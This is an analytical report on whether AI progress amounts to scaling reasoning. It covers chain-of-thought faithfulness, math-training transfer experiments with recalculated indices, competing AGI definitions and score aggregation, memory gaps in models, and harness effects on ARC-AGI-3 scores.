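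But filler is a poor substitute for written steps, because dots are the same whatever the model computes. The model can't use them to record an intermediate result and read it back, as it can with 3,760 and 282. This limits filler to problems that don't need a long sequence of dependent steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that filler helps on some tasks but cannot match ordinary written reasoning. The choice of filler also matters. On one multiplication test, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

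Kambhampati's own explanation, which he gave to Quanta Magazine, is that models perform "approximate retrieval", and that the intermediate text makes it easier to recover something useful from training, much as people mumble to jog their memory. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group also criticises treating the length of a trace as a measure of difficulty or effort.

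Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this picture and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released for its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. But the released text is a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't use it to check his claim. His stronger objection is that critics often test models that are now obsolete. Kambhampati's experiment used models trained on one narrow task, and its results may not apply to a large model trained on ordinary text.

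The experiments show that the written steps can be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the model may still be reasoning. When a model connects three facts while printing meaningless numbers, it is doing something that can't be read in its output but looks more like inference than retrieval.

### Several quantities under one name

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes this way, and that this length has been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, so the figure is rough. *Think Fast* measures length by the number of reasoning tokens an older model needed, and finds a doubling time of about 14 months. Epoch AI notes that RL does not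 seem to be driving this improvement.

"Scaling reasoning" therefore covers growth in at least three quantities: how much a model can work out without writing, how much it gains from writing more, and how often its attempts succeed. Growth in one can support growth in the others, since better pretraining makes RL more effective and RL makes longer answers more useful. But they don't always grow together. RL can raise the success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems a model ever solves, and writing more can lower accuracy.

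Developers are not scaling one known process of inference, and "more reasoning" has no definite meaning until someone says which quantity has increased. A defender of the identity claim could say that all three serve one ability, solving problems that take many dependent steps. It is reasonable to call that ability reasoning, and scores on such problems have risen enormously, but several separate improvements could have raised them.

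## Does training a model to reason improve its other abilities?

Training a model on mathematics can increase whatever grows when developers scale reasoning, and researchers can then check what happens to the model's other abilities. This is the most direct test of the cause and identity claims, because it deliberately changes one ability instead of comparing finished models that differ in many ways. If reasoning drives performance on all tasks, mathematics training should also raise scores on tasks that have little to do with mathematics.

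A model's scores may rise only because it has learned the format of the tests. This is a serious risk with a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model has learned to continue text, so when asked a question it may ramble or give its answer in a form that the grading program can't read. Training on almost any subject can correct these problems.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by comparing over 20 openly downloadable models that had extra training in reasoning. Whether a model kept its other abilities seemed to depend more on the training method than on the model's size or family. Models trained by RL usually kept them, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, often lost some. All nine SFT models in the main comparison got worse,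 on average, at tasks that need little reasoning.

Those models also differed in their training data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy by RL, with a reward for correct final answers, and another by SFT on solutions written by a larger model.

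To measure how far the gains spread, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test, they calculated

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They averaged this over three groups of four tests: mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning. The index for a group is

index = 100% × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100% means the other tests improved as much as the mathematics tests, relative to their starting scores. A negative index means scores on the other tests fell. The RL copy's published index was 79.6% for other reasoning tasks and 29.3% for non-reasoning tasks. These figures appear to strongly support the cause claim.

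### How one test can dominate the index

The underlying scores are less impressive than those figures. The first four tests in this table make up the "other reasoning" group, and the last four make up the "non-reasoning" group.

| Test | Subject | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
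| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |

The average relative gain on the mathematics tests was 176%. ACPBench started from such a low score that its relative gain is more than ten times that of any other test in its group, and CoQA has a similar effect on the second group. The next table gives the index without these two tests. Apart from the published figures, the numbers are this report's calculations from the paper's scores.

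| Index | RL copy | SFT copy |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as published | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 84% | 86% |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15% | −0.5% |
| Non-reasoning, as published | 29% | −41% |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 5% | −37% |

So most of the apparent transfer comes from two tests. The advantage of RL over SFT remains when they are removed, though for other reasoning it appears only when ACPBench is excluded. The index's second weakness is that a small gain in mathematics inflates it. Another SFT copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5% for other reasoning, mainly because its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%.

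ACPBench's starting score of 10.7% is also suspiciously low. The questions were multiple-choice, and random guessing would score higher even with nine options per question. Before RL, the model was probably failing to give readable answers. If so, RL taught it to give readable answers to planning questions, which is useful, but may not have made it much better at planning.

A plausible explanation for the difference between RL and SFT is that in RL the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly adjusts things it already does, while SFT makes it copy another model's habits. Huan and colleagues counted the tokens (words and word fragments) in each answer that the original model would have ranked differently. When they asked for a resignation email, they found 14 such tokens in the RL copy's answer and 158 in the SFT copy's. The 158 included many uses of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively",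 because the SFT copy was writing the email as if it were working through a mathematics problem.

This explains why RL does less damage to other abilities, but it doesn't show that RL improves them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics preserved a more balanced mix of skills than SFT, but that the gains outside mathematics were limited.

### The same experiment run twice

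Ziheng Cheng and colleagues, whose 2026 study of RL scaling curves also covered transfer, repeated the experiment with the same starting model and 48,000 problems from the same dataset. The two groups agree closely on most of the starting scores but not on the results of training:

| Test | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
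| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The second group reported a planning score of 54.3 for the untrained model, which supports the suspicion about the first figure. With that score as the baseline, the gain on the test shrinks from 55 points to 12.

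In the second experiment, with one mathematics test swapped for another, the index is 16% for other reasoning tasks without ACPBench, very close to the 15% in the first. For non-reasoning tasks, it is 125% with CoQA and −1% without it. Mathematics training therefore seems to modestly improve performance in science and coding, with no consistent improvement in tasks that need little reasoning.

The second experiment also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, in the same way. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. Planning, for example, improved by 12 points in Qwen and fell by 4 in Gemma, while correct use of software tools fell by 8 in Qwen and rose by 9 in Gemma. If mathematics training strengthened one ability that all these tasks depend on, the two models' scores should mostly rise or fall together.

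However, this comparison is weaker evidence against the cause claim than it looks. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model hadn't, so only Qwen could still make easy gains in presentation. Gemma also improved little at mathematics, rising from 80.9% to 82.9% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Because the trained skill improved so little, changes in Gemma's other abilities may be mostly noise or side effects.

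Some of the losses also come from the form of the answers. When asked to fetch five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made one correct tool call. The mathematics-trained version made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated itself, so the grader marked it wrong. After SFT, both models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing should get about half the questions right, so they had almost certainly stopped answering in a form the grader accepted.

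Other losses look like real mistakes. For one HaluEval question, the models had to judge whether it was false that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*. The background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. Both models answered in the right format, but the original Qwen model correctly rejected the claim while the mathematics-trained version accepted it.

### Which skills gain from training on others

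Training models on one subject at a time shows whether each subject helps the others equally. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied RL to models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. Each run continued until accuracy stopped rising, so that the model had time to learn the expected answer format.

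Training on other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only with training in the same domain. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on easier tests than on harder ones.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a newer model with 4 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on 5,000 problems from one domain each. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the model must work out which are which. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

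| Trained on | MATH500 | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Other puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Mathematics scores rose by about the same amount whatever the model practised, but logic scores rose greatly only when it practised logic. This is a problem for the identity claim because the logic puzzles, knights and knaves, require strict deduction. If mathematics training had strengthened a general faculty of reasoning, these puzzles are among the tasks where we would most expect a large improvement.

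A defender could reply that the mathematics problems added little reasoning because the model had already seen so much mathematics in pretraining. Both groups suggest a similar explanation for the asymmetry. They propose that RL on any subject brings out skills the model already learned in pretraining, while unfamiliar skills have to be learned from problems that use them. This remains a hypothesis, since neither group measured how much of each subject the pretraining data contained. It also weakens the defender's position, because rising mathematics scores would then be poor evidence that reasoning itself had improved.

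Training can also interfere with skills the model already has. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they reversed the order, the science score ended slightly higher than after science training alone. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found that training on harder mathematics problems instead of ordinary ones raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on the HumanEval programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%. However, the HumanEval score collapsed partway through training, which may point to an unstable run.

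The sharpest contrast is between two models trained at larger scale. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which another group trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME problems but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, which involve filling in a grid from clues about who lives where and owns what. A model of the same size that Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 34.9% on AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. But the puzzle test gives partial credit, so a score near zero suggests that the first model often gave no usable answer, and it is unclear how much of the gap reflects reasoning.

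### Training on conversation and on puzzles

The identity claim requires that gains from training on mathematics spread to other tasks, and that these gains depend on training that exercises reasoning. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the second requirement in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one 4-billion-parameter model with the same RL algorithm and the same number of prompts. One copy practised mathematics and was rewarded for correct answers. Another practised open-ended conversation and was rewarded according to scores from a second model, which was trained on human preferences and judged each response without seeing a correct answer.

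| Test | Before | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on conversation improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after either kind of training. Better formatting can't explain the higher scores, because only 1.8% of the original model's answers had sound reasoning and the wrong format.

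The experiment comes close to having the control group that earlier comparisons lacked. Without the conversation copy, the rise in MATH500 would have looked like the result of practice in mathematics, which seems to account for very little of it except on the hardest problems. The experiment also casts doubt on the size of the gains in the table from Yang and colleagues. Their runs used the same starting model, but its MATH500 score started at only about 40%, compared with 71.6% here. Much of the model's improvement of roughly 20 points in their runs may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer.

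Both kinds of training may have strengthened the same general ability. Human preferences probably favour well-reasoned answers, so the second model may have been rewarding reasoning too. Yin and colleagues mention this possibility. It would support the cause claim, and perhaps the identity claim, but it doesn't explain the conversation scores. Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score less than half as much as conversation training did. Keeping the mathematics problems and changing only the source of the reward raised the score from 29.9 to just 34.3, so good conversation seems to require something that mathematics problems don't exercise.

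The best evidence for the identity claim comes from training on puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles whose answers must satisfy a set of constraints. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%. Imitating puzzle solutions added 7 points, ordinary RL on puzzles added another 6, and the full training recipe added the rest. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so the gain probably doesn't come mostly from better formatting of its answers.

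The researchers also sorted the model's written reasoning into nine kinds of step and tracked how the model combined them during training. Imitation taught the model the individual steps, and RL taught it to join them into longer chains of computing and checking. This fits van der Giessen's definition of reasoning as a small set of repeated procedures. A model that learns to check its work on puzzles can also do so in algebra.

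The puzzle result also fits Thomson's theory of overlapping processes, which predicts gains wherever two tasks share steps. It doesn't imply that checking intermediate results would help a model hold a conversation or remember a fact. Mathematics also improved more readily than any other domain in the other experiments, whatever the training, so one result showing transfer from puzzles to mathematics is weak evidence about transfer in general.

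### How scores can rise without a stronger ability

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues offer a theory that accounts for both gains and losses. In their theory, a model solves a problem by first picking a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that worked on the training problems, and this carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way.

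Suppose a model facing some new task picks strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Training on mathematics favours A and B, which both work there. In the theory's limiting case, the model drops C completely and keeps A and B in their original proportions:

new probability of A = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625

new probability of B = 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375

The effect of this on the model's score depends on which strategies work on the new task. The last column shows SFT on solutions that all use A, which leaves only A in the same limiting case.

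| Strategies that work | Before | After RL | After SFT on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Only C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

These are the chances of picking a strategy that works. The model's chance of success on the first task rises by a quarter, even though it doesn't carry out any strategy better than before. A gain on an untrained task is therefore not enough to show that an underlying ability has grown. The same change in preferences causes the losses, which are larger with SFT because worked solutions may demonstrate only one of several good strategies.

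To check whether real models behave this way, the researchers had another language model classify the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. On one programming question, the original model used three methods and the trained model used the same one every time. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may have been new to the model, and others may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

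The theory is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It plausibly attributes the opposite changes in Qwen and Gemma to differences in their starting preferences and internal representations of the problems. But nobody has a list of a model's strategies for instruction-following or medical exams, so almost any pattern of gains and losses could fit the theory. The calculation also assumes that the model's skill at carrying out strategies on the new task stays the same.

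On BoxNet, a planning task in which the model directs boxes to their targets, mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The rise in Pass@1024 is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell.

On one BoxNet problem, a blue box has to move to a neighbouring square before it can reach its target. Gemma failed this problem in all 1,024 attempts before the mathematics training and solved it in 749 attempts afterwards. The training could still have changed only the model's preferences, if Gemma already had the right strategy but used it extremely rarely. Its original success rate was probably below 0.3%, so training probably made success at least 250 times more likely. For anyone using the model, that is a new ability, whatever changed inside the model.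 It is also real transfer from mathematics to planning, and the cause claim needs more results like it.

### What this says about the largest models

These experiments all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial models, which they can't retrain. The finished models' scores are of limited help, because developers often train a model on several kinds of task at once and the scores don't show which training improved which ability.

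Transfer could well be broader at that scale. If RL mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a model with richer pretraining has more to bring out, and a large model may know subjects that are unfamiliar to a small one. Studies show little sign of this within the range of sizes they cover. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, the RL model with the highest non-reasoning index was the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 32 billion had a slightly negative index. But those models had different training recipes, and the index is too unstable to reveal a trend.

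The small models are also a poor guide to whether reasoning training makes large models less accurate about facts. The score for spotting false statements rose by 5 points in one of the two experiments on the same 14-billion-parameter model and fell by 7 in the other.

Epoch AI says the leading developers buy industry-specific training tasks, which is indirect evidence against the strongest form of the cause claim. But these purchases would make sense even if reasoning carried over fairly well to other abilities. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on 5,000 logic puzzles raised the model's logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on the same number of mathematics problems raised it only to 30%. A developer that wants a model to do accounting will buy accounting tasks whenever that is cheaper than waiting for gains from other training. The developer could get better evidence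 by comparing the model's scores in law, medicine and customer service before and after the accounting training.

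## What does general intelligence need besides reasoning?

A model that has practised thousands of accounting tasks may still begin each working day with no memory of the clients it dealt with the day before. People who regard reasoning as one component among several rely on gaps like this. Their argument is:

1. General intelligence requires several faculties, such as reasoning, memory and perception.
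2. A system can be strong in reasoning and weak in other faculties.
3. Strength in one faculty does not make up for the absence of another.
4. So scaling reasoning alone does not produce general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a system with strong reasoning and weak memory today could still gain better memory as its reasoning improves. The argument also needs the premise that the missing faculties stay missing as reasoning grows. The training experiments support that premise a little, since practice in mathematics did not consistently help with tasks that need little reasoning, but none of them measured memory across sessions.

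### Two lists of faculties

Whether general intelligence requires several faculties depends on how we define it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the AI benchmark foundation ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the single ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to match the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities.

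Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They leave out physical abilities such as touch and movement and end up with ten, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score".

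Google DeepMind has published a different list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches)

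They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to test this.

The two lists define reasoning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning and understanding other people's minds as reasoning, while DeepMind puts planning under executive functions and understanding other minds under social cognition. The claim that AI progress is the scaling of reasoning therefore covers much more of that progress under the first list than under the second. Hendrycks and colleagues also make speed a tenth of their AGI score, but DeepMind leaves it out of its ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

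Neither list proves that general intelligence needs several faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues make this true by definition, and DeepMind offers it as a hypothesis. DeepMind's list also describes only what a system can do, so one mechanism could in principle provide all ten faculties.

DeepMind proposes to measure cognitive faculties in three stages. Evaluators would first test a system on unpublished tasks aimed at particular faculties. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result would be a cognitive profile with a separate score for each faculty instead of one total.

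The paper's three profiles are all hypothetical, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties. DeepMind ran a contest to get these tests built on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026), an entrant's account, describes the contest's premise as the difficulty of telling whether a model is solving a new problem or recalling something from its training data. A cognitive profile would still require giving the winning tests to a representative sample of people.

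### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues did score real models. They graded GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with a maximum of 10 points for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
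| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is good evidence that a system can be strong in reasoning and weak elsewhere. Reasoning improved more than any other ability, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Both models frequently made things up when they didn't know a fact, and neither scored any of the four points for avoiding this. More reasoning can also slow a model down, since GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

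Vision and hearing improved, but probably not because of better reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues credit GPT-4 with no ability to perceive images or sound, and a model that can't take in images won't learn to see them by reasoning better.

The score of zero for storing memories needs more caution. The sample questions ask a system to recall an address from earlier in the day, or to summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw the day before. A product that saves notes about its user could answer some of these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities or which memory features to allow. The score for storing memories could depend largely on which features are allowed.

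These scores are also from 2025, and people graded them by hand. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the same figures that November. At least one of the gaps has probably narrowed since. Under reasoning, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and newer models are much better at something very similar.

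### Why comparing models cannot reveal a missing faculty

The factor analyses of benchmark scores may seem to count against the component argument, because several found one dominant factor. But they could not have found a faculty that every model lacks. Factor analysis starts from correlations, and the correlation between tests A and B is

correlation = covariance of A and B / (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

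If every model scores 0 on a test of storing memories, the test's correlation with any other test is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of 0. The researcher then has to drop the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because its formula gives a model a score of exactly 0 only if the benchmark is infinitely difficult.

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, not what they all lack. A study of a hundred patients with the same severe amnesia could find a strong general factor in their vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial skills, but the correlations would not show that all the patients forget each day by the next morning.

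We can only see a gap that all models share by comparing them with something that doesn't have it, such as people. One suggestion is that this comparison would show the largest difference between crystallized ability (learned knowledge and practised skill) and fluid ability (skill at handling unfamiliar problems). The two are closely linked in people because everyone has limited learning time and memory. A model can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can know as much as an expert while being much worse at unfamiliar problems. If so, a high exam score is weaker evidence of fluid ability in a model than in a person.

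This suggestion doesn't clearly favour the component argument. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* matches fluid ability with on-the-spot reasoning and crystallized ability with general knowledge. By that mapping, models mainly lack reasoning. GPT-4 fits this description well, with 8 points for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, but GPT-5 fits it much less well, with 9 for knowledge and 7 for reasoning.

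Fluid ability can be divided into adapting within a task, where models are relatively strong, and learning efficiently over weeks or months, where they are weaker. The second overlaps heavily with what Hendrycks and colleagues call storing long-term memories, so two people could agree about what a model can't do and still disagree about whether it lacks reasoning or memory.

### How much should one zero count?

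Adding up the ten scores treats strength in one ability as compensation for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so the same system gets 0. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, is even stricter with low scores. The table shows what happens as the tenth ability improves:

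| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 30 | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A missing faculty hardly lowers the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. It rises from 0 to 57 when the memory score goes from 0 to 1, a barely detectable amount of memory. No test is accurate enough to justify giving that one point so much weight.

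Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between these means. He uses a general formula that includes all three:

mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the harmonic mean when p = −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the result over every value of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, whereas GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% on his figures, which are a point higher than those in the table above.

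The 24% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A true zero would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal to zero, so he replaces zeros with about a millionth of full marks. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16%. With a floor of 1% of full marks, it would be about 39%, and Fourati's overall measure would rise from 24% to roughly 36%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 does not test long-term memory and percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

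How much each ability should count is also open to dispute. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weights treat a slow system and one that can't retain anything as equally impaired, even though the slow one can still learn and reason given time, while the other can't build on its experience. The paper proposes weighting each ability mainly by how strongly it depends on the general factor in people, with some allowance for whether other abilities rely on it.

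Reynolds's illustrative weights give reasoning 14% but storing memories only 7%, which is less than it had before. They make GPT-5's missing memory count for less and raise its total in the table above from 57% to 64%. This odd result probably comes from using human data. Nearly everyone can form new memories, so differences in this ability reveal relatively little about how people differ in general ability. They don't show how much a system loses if it lacks the ability entirely. Reynolds describes the weights as provisional and would eventually like to set them by weakening one ability of an AI system and seeing what else gets worse.

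Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting a system's full profile of abilities.

Whether a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another depends on the task, so no method of averaging can establish it. A model that can't do a multiplication in one step can write out the partial results. But no amount of reasoning will recover what was said in a conversation of which the model has no record.

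### Notes, long contexts and tools

The main reply to the component argument is that developers can supply substitutes for missing faculties. A model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, can hold the documents and conversations a person would remember. A search tool can look up facts the model doesn't know reliably.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of generality. Long contexts require a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they won't work for tasks that take days or weeks. If an employee's meetings, messages and documents add up to 50,000 tokens a day, they would fill a 200,000-token context window in four days. The system can summarise older material to make room, but it has to select what to keep before it is clear which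 details will matter.

Notes are also better for storing facts than skills. A beginner with a book of every chess pattern a grandmaster knows would still play badly. This objection is weaker for AI, because a model can search such a book much faster than a person can. But practice changes how a person sees the board, while a model with fixed parameters still has to find and apply the right note every time.

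Continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it gains experience, would address this more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that continually adjusts the model's parameters. To distinguish lasting learning from note-taking, Reynolds proposes teaching the system something, closing the session, and testing it later without any external support.

By contrast, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people use the complete product anyway. But Burnell's team acknowledges that it would be strange to say a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of search if the system can look everything up.

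Their approach makes sense for finding out what AI can do. But it doesn't support the claim that reasoning is sufficient for general intelligence, because a memory that engineers had to add is still a separate advance.

A different reply is that human categories may not fit machines. DeepMind accepts that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly. Some evidence supports this reply. The four abilities that Ilić and Gignac expected from research on people did not fit the scores of language models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked models on human psychological tests. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the order was reversed. That finding is partly about attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about tests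 of ability.

This is a good reason to doubt any exact list of ten faculties, but it does little to explain away the gap in memory. A job that builds on last month's work requires information from last month, whether that information is stored in a brain, a database or a set of parameters.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games, is the best available test of these replies. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with a human baseline, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

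When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. This rise within six months shows that the failure in March was not proof of a missing faculty.

Those scores leave out most of the memory features that developers build into their products. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest parts of the game's history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from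 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. Astra's scores differed enormously between them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
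|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

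### How each side can claim the difference

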